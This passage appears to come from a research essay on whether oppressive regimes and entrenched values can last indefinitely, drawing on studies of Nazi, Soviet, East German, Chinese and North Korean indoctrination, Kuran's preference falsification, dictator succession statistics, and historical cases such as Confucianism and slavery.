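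Soviet citizens who had lived for decades under the regime are a better test of slower methods. In 1950 and 1951, a Harvard project interviewed Soviet refugees living in West Germany, Austria and the United States. Most had left the Soviet Union during the Second World War. The researchers collected more than 700 interviews and well over 2,000 written questionnaires, which Alex Inkeles and Raymond Bauer drew on in *The Soviet Citizen* (1959).

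Soviet refugees hated the police terror and the collective farms, but large majorities approved of free education, state medical care and government ownership of heavy industry. Asked what they would keep if the regime fell, they named the schools and the health service most often. Younger refugees, who had known no other system, tended to accept its basic institutions more readily than their elders did. The regime had therefore changed what many people thought a government should provide, without making them willing to live under Stalin. Refugees are not a fair sample, but they probably understate support for the system, since those who stayed presumably liked it at least as much.

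### Schooling children

Children have fewer earlier beliefs to give up than adults. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, the economists Voigtländer and Voth (2015) examined whether Germans who grew up under Hitler still held Nazi views half a century later. They used data on about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities from the German General Social Survey, in which a representative sample answered questions about Jews in 1996 and 2006. One question, which they quote in *Taught to hate*, was whether Jews try to exploit their victim status for financial gain.

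Germans who grew up under the Nazis were much more anti-Semitic than those born before or after them. They were two to three times as likely as the population overall to be committed anti-Semites, meaning people who gave extreme answers to a whole range of questions. People born in the 1920s and 1930s also had a markedly worse opinion of Jews on average, so a few fanatics do not account for the difference. Old age cannot easily explain it either, because people born earlier were older still but less prejudiced.

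Voth's *Brainwashing for the long run* (2015) lists school lessons, the Hitler Youth, radio, print and film as the ways the regime reached the young. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schooling was probably the most effective, ahead of radio and cinema. The lessons worked best where they agreed with what people already thought. Voigtländer and Voth found the largest increases in anti-Jewish attitudes among people born in districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914. In a Jerusalem Post report (Sokol 2015), Voth says that indoctrination "has to be compatible to something people already believe". This fits Voegelin's point about situations and responses quite well, since the same school system produced different results depending on the beliefs children brought from home.

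The study counts against Arendt's remark that a released prisoner finds his character unchanged. The Reich lasted twelve years, West Germany then taught the opposite for decades, and the effect of those twelve years was still measurable in 2006. But the survey also shows the limits of what the Nazis achieved. Even in the worst-affected generation, committed anti-Semites were a minority. Sokol reports that 17 per cent of the whole sample thought Jews were to blame for their fate and 21 per cent wanted to deny them equal rights. Prejudice against Jews is also only one element of Nazism. Many people who kept that prejudice went on to vote in free elections and serve in a democratic state, so Nazi schooling had not made them unfit for other kinds of government.

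Respondents may also have lied. After 1945, Germans had good reason to hide anti-Semitic opinions from an interviewer, so these opinions could have been more common than the answers suggest. If people from the Nazi generation were more candid than younger Germans, the true gap between generations would be smaller than the measured one. The difference between districts is harder to explain this way, because candour would also have to follow pre-1914 voting patterns.

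Between 2004 and 2010, China's provinces introduced a new politics curriculum in different years, so pupils only a year apart in age could have studied different textbooks under the same government. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni and several co-authors used this timing to isolate the effect of the textbooks. They surveyed roughly 2,000 students at Peking University and compared those who had used the new textbooks with those from the same province who had just missed them.

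The government had stated the reform's aims in official documents, so Cantoni and his colleagues could compare the results with them. Students with the new books viewed China's system of government more favourably, had a different idea of what democracy meant, and were more sceptical of free markets, broadly as the authorities had wanted. The evidence that they also behaved differently was mixed. The students came from one of the country's most selective universities and may be better than most at learning what examiners want. They were also answering a few years after leaving school, while the government still controlled much of what they read. The study therefore shows that a government can adjust opinions through textbooks, but not how long the change would outlast the government.

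### East Germans after 1990

The division of Germany provides a test on a much larger scale. For about forty-five years, East Germany was communist and West Germany capitalist, and then the communist state disappeared. In *Good-bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) examined whether this had left East and West Germans wanting different things from government. They used the 1997 and 2002 rounds of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey in which respondents said whether the state or private individuals and organisations should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care.

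East Germans were more in favour of the state than West Germans on every question. In 1997 the difference was roughly 15 to 18 percentage points, after allowing for income, education, employment and family circumstances. According to NBER's summary of the study, *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, one possible explanation is that decades of state intervention and indoctrination taught people to see the state as essential to their well-being. The effect was strongest among older people, who had spent more of their lives under communism. The two groups moved closer together between 1997 and 2002, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that the difference would disappear in one to two generations.

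That estimate now looks optimistic. The panel survey repeated the questions in 2017, and except on support for the unemployed, the gap had hardly narrowed since 2002. At that pace, East and West Germans would agree about financial support for the sick in about 2115, and for people who need care a century after that. These dates are not reliable forecasts. The gap closed slowly because opinion shifted towards state support in both East and West after 2002, and the views of individual East and West Germans did not move significantly closer on average. Most of the convergence that did occur came from younger people replacing older ones who died. The communist state also influenced the views of people born after it ended. Germans born in the 1990s to East German parents favoured state support more than those with West German parents, wherever they themselves lived.

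Some economists doubt that reunification is a clean experiment, because the two regions already differed before the division and the people who moved west before the Berlin Wall was built were not a random group. High unemployment in the East after 1990 also explains part of the gap. Neither objection easily explains the pattern by age. Still, the gap is modest. In 2017, 74 per cent of East Germans and 69 per cent of West Germans wanted the state to take responsibility for the unemployed. After forty-five years of one-party rule, East and West Germans differed about as much as neighbouring Western democracies might.

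The survey did not measure loyalty to the old regime, but the generation that told interviewers in 1997 that the state should look after people had watched the East German state fall in 1989, and some of them had marched against it. Like the Soviet refugees, they still favored what the regime had provided after they no longer lived under it. Schooling and daily life under a dictatorship can change what people believe, sometimes for the rest of their lives, but none of these studies found a population that would never resist.

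However, researchers can interview people freely only after a regime has fallen or the people have left it. A regime that had completely remade its subjects would produce no refugees and would still be in power, so the record is bound to contain mostly failures and partial successes. It can show that the methods used so far did not work well enough in the countries that historians and economists have been able to study.

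### How apparent consent collapses

It is hard to tell from outside whether people have been remade or are just keeping quiet. The economist Timur Kuran called the second condition "preference falsification", in which people who fear the consequences of honesty publicly express preferences they do not hold. He applied the idea to the revolutions of 1989 in a 1991 article and developed it in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995).

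In Kuran's account, people weigh the risk of speaking out against the discomfort of hiding their real views. The risk falls as more people speak out, since the police cannot arrest everyone and a large crowd suggests that the regime may lose. So each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before they will join. Nobody knows other people's thresholds, and many people may not know their own until they have to decide.

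Suppose eight people work in a factory, with the thresholds in the middle column below. One night the police arrest Bernd's brother. Bernd becomes slightly angrier, and his threshold falls from two to one, while everyone else's stays the same.

| Worker | Protesters needed before the arrest | Protesters needed after the arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 |
| Bernd | 2 | 1 |
| Clara | 2 | 2 |
| Dieter | 3 | 3 |
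| Emil | 4 | 4 |
| Frieda | 5 | 5 |
| Georg | 6 | 6 |
| Helga | 8 | 8 |

Before the arrest, Anna protests alone. Bernd and Clara would each join if they saw two protesters, but they see only one, so they stay at their machines, as does everyone else. A visitor would conclude that Anna is a crank and the other seven workers are content. After the arrest, Anna goes out and Bernd joins her. Two protesters are enough for Clara to join, and three are enough for Dieter. Emil, Frieda and Georg follow in turn, until seven of the eight workers are outside. Helga, who may sincerely support the regime, never joins, because she would need to see eight others protesting and there are only seven.

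The average threshold has fallen only from 3.75 to 3.625, a change too small for an opinion poll to detect, but the number of protesters has risen from one to seven. This explains how a regime can seem to have everyone's consent one month and almost nobody's the next, without anyone having been converted. It also suggests why such collapses surprise their own participants. Kuran cites a survey by Germany's Allensbach Institute a few months after the Wall opened, in which 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise and only 5 per cent said they had expected it.

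By the same arithmetic, a regime that everybody hates can survive. If Dieter needed four protesters instead of three, the protest after the arrest would stop at Anna, Bernd and Clara, even though the other five workers would be as unhappy as before. The police could also keep the protest from spreading by arresting Anna early each morning. Such a gap in the sequence can last for decades. So apparent consent is weak evidence that people are content, and even learning that they are secretly unhappy gives little reason to expect a revolt soon.

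Kuran thought this silence could become more durable over time. When nobody objects in public, parents who know the case against the regime keep it to themselves, and their children may grow up without ever thinking of it. The parents' lies can then become something closer to belief in the next generation. This may be the most plausible way for an ordinary dictatorship to make its people unwilling as well as unable to rebel, and it does not require camps. East Germany failed to do this in forty years, but in its last two decades most East German homes could receive West German television, so many children could hear the objections every evening.

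### Do the same motives return with every generation?

Even a regime with excellent schools has to start again with each child. Arendt found hope in the constant arrival of new people, which she called natality. Evolutionary psychology suggests a biological reason why rulers might never finish remaking the people they rule. On this view, people favour their own children, stand by their relatives and resent being dominated because ancestors with those motives left more descendants. A school can redirect such motives or teach children to be ashamed of them. But its lessons are not passed on genetically, so even the children of loyal citizens are born with the same motives as everyone else.

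If a regime lasted for tens of thousands of generations, the population it ruled would keep evolving. Any inherited trait that helped people get round the rules and raise more children would spread, and the rulers would gradually face subjects unlike those their methods were designed for. The ruling family would change too. A dictator passes on half his genes to a child and, on average, a quarter to a grandchild and about a thousandth to a descendant ten generations later. His heirs would be unlikely to share whatever unusual combination of traits made him want this particular order.

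This gives some support to Voegelin's belief in a constant human nature without relying on a definition. On this account, human nature is constant because inheritance changes slowly, so in principle it could change. But inherited traits do not necessarily prevent a regime from lasting. People in ancient Egypt presumably loved their children and resented bullies, and the pharaohs still ruled them for most of three thousand years. A dictator can also use people's loyalty to relatives to deter rebellion, by punishing a rebel's whole family. And people seem to inherit a tendency to conform and defer to high-status individuals as well as a dislike of being dominated.

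Natural selection could also work in the rulers' favour. A state that killed or sterilised its rebels in every generation would be breeding for obedience, whether or not it meant to. The direction of selection might not matter, because ten thousand human generations take about 250,000 years, which would give a government many chances to develop new methods of control. The inherited motives do explain why indoctrination has to be continuous, and why a regime that relaxes its efforts for one generation may lose much of what it has gained. But they would protect people from permanent rule only as long as rulers could not control which motives children are born with.

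## What has ended oppressive regimes so far?

Most of the twentieth century's harshest regimes fell or became much milder within a few decades of taking power. The economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked in *The totalitarian threat* whether their short lives were "inherent or accidental". If such regimes always cause their own failure, as Arendt believed, nobody needs to worry about a permanent one, but if they were just unlucky, a later ruler could study their mistakes and last much longer.

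In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan uses "totalitarian" for governments that try to turn people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. He thinks most of the evidence suggests that these regimes ended by accident, but he admits the evidence is limited because there have been few of them. He counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one data point.

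### Defeat, and successors who relaxed control

Caplan's clearest case is Nazi Germany, where he argues that only crushing military defeat removed the regime. According to him, Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his own generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. In his view, a more cautious Hitler would have stayed dictator for life. Caplan somewhat overstates how safe Hitler was. In November 1939 a carpenter named Georg Elser planted a time bomb in a Munich beer hall, and it exploded thirteen minutes after Hitler had left. Army officers came close to killing him in July 1944. But neither plot grew out of a mass movement, and Germany was already losing the war by the time of the second. Foreign troops also ended Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia, which Vietnam invaded at the end of 1978.

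Stalin and Mao were less expansionist than Hitler, and both ruled until they died. Their regimes then faced what Caplan calls the problem of succession, because a ruler can't be sure his successors will want what he wanted. Khrushchev kept the structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and let Alexander Solzhenitsyn publish some of his writing. In China, Deng Xiaoping won a brief power struggle after Mao's death in 1976, returned farming to private hands in practice and moved towards a market economy. Caplan says China remained a dictatorship but was no longer totalitarian.

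Caplan rejects the explanation that communist regimes ended because communism stopped working. He points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good. He concludes that the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. In a 2010 Econlib blog post, he wrote that Stalin in Gorbachev's position would have murdered a few million people and held on to power.

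This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that misery alone brings tyrants down. It is less convincing about the 1980s, when Soviet growth had slowed badly and the price of oil, the country's main export, collapsed, leaving Gorbachev with fewer good options than Khrushchev had. But Stalin had responded to much worse crises with more force, so the economy can't fully explain why Gorbachev used less.

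Caplan argues that the successors were milder because they could see how people lived in freer countries. Senior officials travelled more than anyone else, and it was obvious to them that people there were richer and happier. He doesn't trace this effect in individual officials, but some fit his explanation. Alexander Yakovlev, who designed much of Gorbachev's policy of openness, had studied at Columbia University and spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. Boris Yeltsin was badly shaken by a visit to an ordinary Texas supermarket in 1989.

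A regime could try to keep its future leaders from losing faith in it by cutting off contact with the outside world. But Caplan thinks this only delays the problem, because an isolated country can't borrow ideas, falls behind its neighbours and may eventually become so weak that they can remove its government at little risk to themselves. So the rulers have to choose between successors who have lost faith and a country too weak to defend itself. He thinks this dilemma would disappear if there were no freer countries to compare with.

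The comparison with freer countries explains 1985 better than 1953. Stalin's heirs had a more immediate reason to end the terror. They had seen him order their colleagues shot, and they might be killed too if it continued. Within four months of his death they arrested his former police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, and they executed him that December. After that, the losers of Kremlin power struggles usually lived. Georgy Malenkov ended up managing a power station in Kazakhstan, and Khrushchev received a pension.

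Which motive was stronger matters a great deal. If successors ease the terror because they have seen Western shops, a regime with no neighbours might keep it up indefinitely. If they ease it because none of them wants to be the next victim, terror would probably decline even under a government that ruled the whole world, though the dictatorship could continue without it.

Caplan also thinks the communists could have tried much harder to keep reformers out of power. The Politburo, the Soviet Party's ruling committee, could have considered only hard-liners for the top job, and Mao could have had Deng killed instead of purging him. But reformers are easier to identify in hindsight. Andrei Gromyko, foreign minister since 1957 and no reformer himself, proposed Gorbachev as leader in 1985. Kuran's work on concealed opinions suggests that officials who want promotion have more reason than most people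 to hide their doubts. A purge severe enough to catch the hidden sceptics would also frighten loyal officials, who might then see the ruler as the bigger danger.

### Could communist regimes reform themselves?

In 1979 the political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick argued that communist regimes do not turn into democracies by their own efforts. Her essay *Dictatorships and Double Standards*, in the magazine Commentary, contrasted them with traditional autocracies, which mostly leave people's work, worship and family life alone and sometimes become democratic. She wrote that no communist society had ever become democratic, which was true at the time.

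But foreign force explains part of that record. Hungary's communist government promised free elections in 1956, and Czechoslovakia's abolished censorship in 1968. Both times the Soviet army invaded. By 1979 nobody knew what these regimes would do if Moscow left them alone.

Ten years later, in early 1989, Poland's communist government negotiated with the trade union Solidarity, and it lost the elections that followed. Hungary's communists also negotiated their way out of power. One can argue that this was not really reform from within, since it depended on Gorbachev's decision not to send troops. That argument doesn't work for the Soviet Union, where the Party's own leader introduced contested elections and gave up the Party's legal monopoly of power. Kirkpatrick accepted that events had overtaken her argument, and called her next book *The Withering Away of the Totalitarian State... and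 Other Surprises* (1990).

Her claim was wrong as a general rule, but it described several countries fairly well. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) counts sixteen communist countries in 1988. Five of them soon ceased to exist, including the Soviet Union and East Germany, and Afghanistan fell to warlords. Of the remaining ten, five democratised and five kept their old regimes. *Understanding Communist Collapse and Resilience* (Dimitrov 2013) lists five countries where communist parties stayed in power: China, Vietnam, Laos, Cuba and North Korea.

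China is a difficult case for Caplan as well as for Kirkpatrick. It shows that a successor can give up much of his predecessor's programme and still be ruthless about keeping power. Deng was the kind of moderate successor Caplan describes, and he relaxed control over how people farmed and traded. But he did not intend to let anyone vote the Party out, and in June 1989 he sent the army to clear protesters from the centre of Beijing.

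In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way explain why some regimes survive. They found that regimes born in violent social revolution last much longer on average than other autocracies. They argue that revolutionaries who attack the existing order provoke a counter-attack, often a civil war or a foreign invasion. Some revolutionary governments lose and soon fall. Those that win end up with united leaders, an army and police force built by their own party, and no landlords, churches or old officer corps strong enough to organise against them. This fits China, Vietnam and Cuba well. By contrast, most of the East European regimes that fell in 1989 had arrived with the Soviet army and had never won a war of their own.

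The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Albania also had their own revolutions, but their regimes still collapsed. By then, most of the revolutionaries were dead or very old. Levitsky and Way think the loyalty that comes from shared combat fades as the founding generation dies, so some of the durability they describe is temporary. The essays in Dimitrov's *Why Communism Did Not Collapse* attribute the survival of communist regimes more to later changes in institutions. The two explanations are compatible, since veterans may hold a party together long enough for it to develop other ways to survive.

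### What happens when a dictator falls or dies?

Few of the world's dictatorships have been totalitarian, so statistics about all dictatorships test Caplan's argument only indirectly. But they help show how often a change of ruler brings down the system, which his handful of cases cannot establish.

Geddes and her co-authors recorded 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the rules, written or not, about which group leaders can come from and who influences policy. Iran was autocratic both before and after 1979, but they count the rule of its last two shahs as one regime and the clerical state that replaced it as another. Regimes lasted about twice as long on average as individual dictators, who held power for about seven years. Only about 45 per cent of leadership changes ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy,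 so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes brought democracy.

Most oppressive regimes have ended by force. Coups, uprisings, insurgencies or invasions ended more than 80 per cent of the regimes built around one man and more than 60 per cent of those run by a dominant party. Military juntas more often left power through negotiation. Nearly three-quarters of the regimes that ended without force were followed by democracy, compared with fewer than one in five of those that ended by force. Geddes and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove that peaceful methods work better, because the countries may already have differed in other ways.

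Regimes usually survive the death of a ruler in office. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, conclude that, unlike most leadership transitions, such deaths rarely create an opening for political change. According to their figures in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, 79 autocrats died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime was intact a year later in 87 per cent of cases and five years later in 76 per cent. When leaders left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits, the figures were 43 and 32 per cent. Coups followed only 6 per cent of the deaths.

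Dictatorships usually survive a leader's death in office, probably because the people around him have supported him until then and could all lose their privileges in a fight over his job. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016 after about 25 years in power, his prime minister took over smoothly, although the constitution said the job should have gone to the chairman of the senate. The regimes that collapse mostly lack a strong party or army to organise the handover. Of these highly personal dictatorships, 22 per cent collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6 per cent of the rest.

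These figures show that a ruling group usually survives its leader's death, but they don't show whether his policies do. They are therefore consistent with Caplan's view that succession is the main threat to a totalitarian regime. By these criteria, the Soviet regime survived Stalin's death and the Chinese regime survived Mao's, but Caplan's point is that those who remained in power stopped doing what Stalin and Mao had wanted.

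Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, found that repression tends to ease in the five years after a dictator leaves, especially if he had ruled for twenty years or more and kept power in his own hands. This partly supports Caplan. But Kendall-Taylor and Frantz suggest that some of the improvement may just be a return to normal, because long-serving dictators become more repressive towards the end. They also note that the improvement may not last. In the Soviet Union, Khrushchev liberalised, Brezhnev reversed much of it, and Gorbachev liberalised again.

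The terror mostly ended when Stalin died in 1953, but the economic system he built lasted nearly forty years longer. An article from the Hoover Institution says that his successors could have chosen deep economic reform then. Soviet leaders instead kept the command economy essentially unchanged from 1930 to 1985, apart from occasionally rearranging the ministries.

Sudden deaths may be more dangerous to a regime than expected ones, perhaps because a long illness gives the ruler's inner circle time to agree on an heir. In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2009) compared successful assassination attempts with failed ones from 1875 to 2004, reasoning that whether an attempt succeeds is largely luck. They found that killing an autocrat leads on average to a lasting move towards democracy. But the contrast with peaceful deaths may partly reflect differences between countries where people try to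 kill their rulers and countries where they don't.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* reports an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that a cure for ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four years longer. The number is low because most dictators lose power before old age can kill them. If a ruler has a 10 per cent chance of being overthrown each year, he will probably be gone within seven years whether he ages or not.

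That average is a poor guide to long-ruling dictators, who matter most here. The political scientist Milan Svolik, cited by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, found that the longer a dictator has ruled, the less likely his inner circle is to remove him. Among personal dictators since the Cold War who had ruled for at least twenty years and reached 65, half died in office. For these men, ending ageing would remove about half the risk to their rule. Stalin and Mao were in this position, and Caplan thinks that with enough life extension both would still be in power. Nobody can know that, but it is a more reasonable guess than Sandberg's average would suggest.

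### North Korea

North Korea has been totalitarian in the general sense for longer than any other state. Kim Il Sung founded it in September 1948, and in 2022 his family's rule passed the 74 years that the Soviet regime had lasted, from November 1917 to December 1991. (The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives the Soviets 79 years, which is too many. The 69 years in *After Putin* run from the formal creation of the USSR in 1922.)

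North Korea's regime has survived nearly everything that ended the others. It lost most of its territory in the Korean War before Chinese troops rescued it in late 1950. Its main patron, the Soviet Union, collapsed in 1991. Kim Il Sung died in 1994, just before a famine that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. His son and successor, Kim Jong Il, died in 2011, the year after Caplan had used him as an example of a tyrant who knew how to stay in power. Kim Jong Il's son, Kim Jong Un, then took over.

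Family succession may avoid part of Caplan's problem. A reader quoted in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* suggests that a ruthless dictator eliminates anyone as ruthless as himself, so only milder people are left to succeed him. A ruling family can protect an equally brutal heir. This is speculation, but Kim Jong Un had his powerful uncle executed in 2013, two years after taking over, which is not how Khrushchev or Deng dealt with their defeated rivals.

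Kim is also a problem for the theory that successors lose faith after seeing freer countries. He went to school in Switzerland as a teenager and by most accounts enjoyed it. Perhaps what an heir has seen matters less than what he would lose by changing things. A Soviet reformer could hope to become a popular politician or at least retire safely, but a North Korean reformer would risk South Korea absorbing his country and putting him on trial.

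Caplan predicted that hermit states would fall so far behind that their neighbours could remove them at little risk. North Korea has fallen very far behind, but it has had nuclear weapons since 2006, and before that it had enough artillery within range of Seoul to deter an attack. A poor country can evidently make itself too dangerous to invade. North Korea also had help from China, which fought for it and has traded with it ever since, and not every regime can count on such a neighbour.

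Kim Il Sung's family has held power in North Korea for three generations, but the country has changed somewhat since his rule. When the state stopped delivering food in the 1990s, people started trading in illegal markets, which the government has alternately tolerated and suppressed. People also smuggle in foreign films on memory sticks, despite severe punishments.

### How safe would a regime have to be?

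Seventy-eight years is long for a dictatorship but short compared with the thousands or millions of years discussed in the literature on lock-in. One way to compare these timescales is to use the hazard rate, the chance that something that has survived so far will end in the next year. Geddes and her co-authors put this at about 2 per cent for monarchies and 13 per cent for military regimes. The table shows what would follow if these rates never changed.

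| Chance of ending each year | Half are gone after | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (military regimes) | 5 years | 1 in 1 million | effectively none |
| 2% (monarchies) | 34 years | 13 in 100 | 1 in 600 million |
| 1% | 69 years | 37 in 100 | 4 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90 in 100 | 37 in 100 |

A regime would need a yearly risk of ending of about one in 10 million to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years. The monarchies in the data had a yearly risk about 200,000 times higher.

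The same arithmetic makes North Korea look less extraordinary. The median regime in the data lasted 14 years, which implies a steady risk of ending of about 5 per cent a year. At that rate, about 2 regimes in 100 would reach 75 years through luck alone, or about six of the 280 in the data, given enough time. North Korea's age by itself therefore doesn't prove that it has special advantages, though it may well have some.

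### Do regimes get stronger or weaker with age?

All of this assumes a constant risk, and a small but steady decline would greatly change the answer. A regime with a constant 2 per cent chance of ending each year would almost certainly end within a few centuries. If it started at 2 per cent but halved that risk every ten years, it would have roughly a two in three chance of never ending, because all the later decades together would add less risk than the first. MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity depends on this kind of decline.

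Historical evidence doesn't show such a decline. In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman examined 41 ancient empires and found that their lifespans fitted a constant risk of collapse, with an old empire no more or less likely to fall in the next year than a young one. The empires lasted about 220 years on average, which implies a yearly risk of a little under half a per cent. At that rate, about one empire in a hundred would reach a thousand years.

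In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues used much more data, analysing hundreds of premodern states with the methods that doctors use to study the risk of death. They found that the chance that a state would end rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest several possible reasons, including damage to the land, growing inequality and elites who take an increasing share for themselves, but they can't tell from their data which of these was responsible.

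The studies may differ only because 41 empires are too few to reveal the pattern. Scheffer's result may also make young states look safer than they were, because states that fell after a few years leave less for historians to find. And premodern states are a doubtful guide to modern regimes, almost none of which have lasted long enough to reach the age at which the risk levelled off.

When old dictatorships seem more secure than new ones, the reason may only be that the weak ones have already fallen. Suppose fifty fragile regimes each have a 10 per cent yearly risk of falling, and fifty sturdy ones each have a 1 per cent risk. The average risk in the first year is 5.5 per cent. After fifty years, nearly all the fragile regimes have gone and about thirty sturdy ones remain, so the average risk has dropped to 1.1 per cent even though no regime has become safer. This effect makes Scheffer's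 finding that risk rises with age more striking, because the loss of weak regimes should have pushed the risk down.

Nobody has found that the yearly risk of a state ending keeps falling towards zero, in ancient or modern times. Individual dictators do become safer from their inner circle for a while, but their risk of dying rises as they get old.

### Rivals, mortality and cooperation

Some dangers to a regime exist only because other countries do, including invasion, disillusioning comparisons with richer countries and the pressure to keep up with them. But other countries have also kept regimes in power, as the Soviet Union did by sending tanks into Hungary and China did by sending soldiers into Korea. Caplan repeats Orwell's suggestion that even hostile states can prop each other up, since a foreign enemy helps to maintain ideological enthusiasm. A regime that had defeated every other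 country would be safe from invasion, but it would have no foreign enemy to blame and no ally to call on for help.

Mortality causes both the succession problem and the loss of the generation that fought for the regime. Judging by the evidence on deaths in office, it threatens a ruler's aims more than it threatens the ruling group. A party that only wants to stay in power can survive the deaths of successive leaders, but a founder who wants his particular beliefs enforced in a thousand years has a much harder problem, because those beliefs could change with each heir.

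Coups and most successful revolts are possible because rulers need other people. Caplan writes in his lecture notes that almost all dictators have had to take account of other powerful people or risk a coup, and that even Stalin's USSR and the Kims' North Korea only come close to rule by one man. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that long-serving autocrats who died in office usually had an inner circle that agreed on using force. Karimov's security services obeyed when he ordered violence against protesters at Andijan in 2005, and he ruled for another eleven years. In Burkina Faso, Blaise Compaoré's allies began to desert him in 2010, and part of his army mutinied in 2011. When large crowds protested against him in 2014, he had to resign.

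The Soviet hard-liners who tried to save the old order in August 1991 included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB. They were willing to use force, so they don't fit Caplan's picture of leaders who had lost the will to use it. But the officers they needed to storm the Russian parliament refused, and the coup collapsed in three days.

Some of the other dangers to a regime also arise from its need for cooperation. A richer neighbour can demoralise a regime only because the regime depends on officials who can lose heart, and a ruler's death matters mainly because his power has to pass to someone with ideas of his own. Invasion, however, can end a regime even when people still cooperate with it. Most German soldiers were still obeying orders in the spring of 1945, but Germany was defeated anyway.

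## Do values and laws outlast the people who set them?

Germany's civil code took effect on 1 January 1900, under an emperor. It outlasted the monarchy, the Weimar Republic and the Nazi regime, and after many amendments it still governs contracts and inheritance there. Laws and values can survive the regimes that adopted them, so the short duration of dictatorships is a poor guide to how long a belief might last. A founder who cared only about his principles could lose power and still get much of what he wanted.

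William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that values are often easy to influence for a while and then become much harder to change. He calls this pattern "early plasticity, later rigidity" and compares history to molten glass (quoted in Schliesser 2022, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*). His historical cases include the rise of Confucianism in China, the destruction of Catharism in medieval France and the abolition of slavery.

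### Confucians and Cathars

In the centuries before 221 BC, China had frequent wars and rival schools of philosophy. A Happier World, which made a video series about MacAskill's book, describes three of these schools. Confucians taught respect for parents and rulers, Legalists wanted heavy punishments and a strong state, and Mohists thought people should care about others as much as about themselves. The state of Qin, which favoured Legalism, conquered the rest of China in 221 BC and suppressed the other schools, but its dynasty collapsed fifteen years later. The Han dynasty that followed gradually adopted Confucianism. Emperor Wu, who reigned from 141 to 87 BC, founded an academy to train officials in the Confucian classics, and later dynasties examined candidates for office on those classics until 1905.

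Confucianism therefore kept an official position, with interruptions, for about two thousand years, much longer than any dynasty. MacAskill thinks another school could have won, and the historian Liang Cai's account makes the outcome look even more accidental. In *Witchcraft and the Rise of the First Confucian Empire* (2014), she argues that Confucians held few top posts under Wu and rose only after a witchcraft scandal late in his reign destroyed many of the families above them.

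But the doctrine changed so much over those two thousand years that Confucius might not have recognised all of it as his own. Buddhism and Daoism had more influence than Confucianism at some courts. Candidates in the last examinations studied the classics through the commentaries of Zhu Xi, who died in 1200 and was partly answering Buddhist ideas that Confucius had never encountered.

Schliesser complains that MacAskill mentions institutions but gives them no role in his argument. Institutions were probably the main reason Confucianism lasted in China. Every new dynasty, including those founded by Mongol and Manchu conquerors, needed officials, and the people who knew how to run the country had spent their youth memorising Confucian books. Ambitious families therefore had a strong reason to keep teaching those books. Once the government abolished the civil service examinations and the last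 dynasty fell in 1912, Confucianism quickly lost its official position, although many Chinese people still believed that children owe their parents obedience. The communists suppressed Confucianism after 1949, and A Happier World reports that it is now reviving.

The values of Catharism did not survive. Churchmen accused many people in southern France of believing that an evil power had created the material world. Pope Innocent III called a crusade against them in 1208, and the crusaders massacred the people of Béziers in 1209. The war lasted until 1229, and inquisitors then hunted the remaining believers for most of a century. In 1321 the authorities burned Guillaume Bélibaste, the last known Cathar preacher in the region.

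Historians disagree about what the crusaders destroyed. R. I. Moore argues in *The War on Heresy* (2012) that the organised Cathar church, with its own bishops and doctrine, existed largely in the imagination of its persecutors. Other medievalists defend the traditional account. The crusade killed a great many people, but if Moore is right, it is weaker evidence that an army can eliminate a worldview. The Waldensians, whom the Church had condemned as heretics in 1184, survived in Alpine valleys too remote for persecutors to reach them all, and they still have congregations in Italy.

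### Was the end of slavery an accident?

Slavery lasted even longer than official Confucianism. What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* estimate that in many agricultural societies around 10 to 20 per cent of people were slaves. The historian Christopher Brown told 80,000 Hours that slavery was the norm for most of recorded history. Before the eighteenth century, he said, critics challenged particular practices in particular places, but nobody organised a movement against slavery itself. Today it is illegal everywhere, though it continues underground.

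MacAskill concludes that abolition might never have happened. If he is right, abolition does not prove that even the most deeply rooted injustice eventually ends.

The main alternative explanation used to be economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, explains that research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits, while the claim about ideas lasted longer. According to The New York Review of Books, the historian Seymour Drescher called Britain's abolition of its slave trade "econocide". MacAskill writes that the price of sugar rose by about half when Britain abolished slavery, and that the government paid slave owners £20 million, or 40 per cent of its annual spending.

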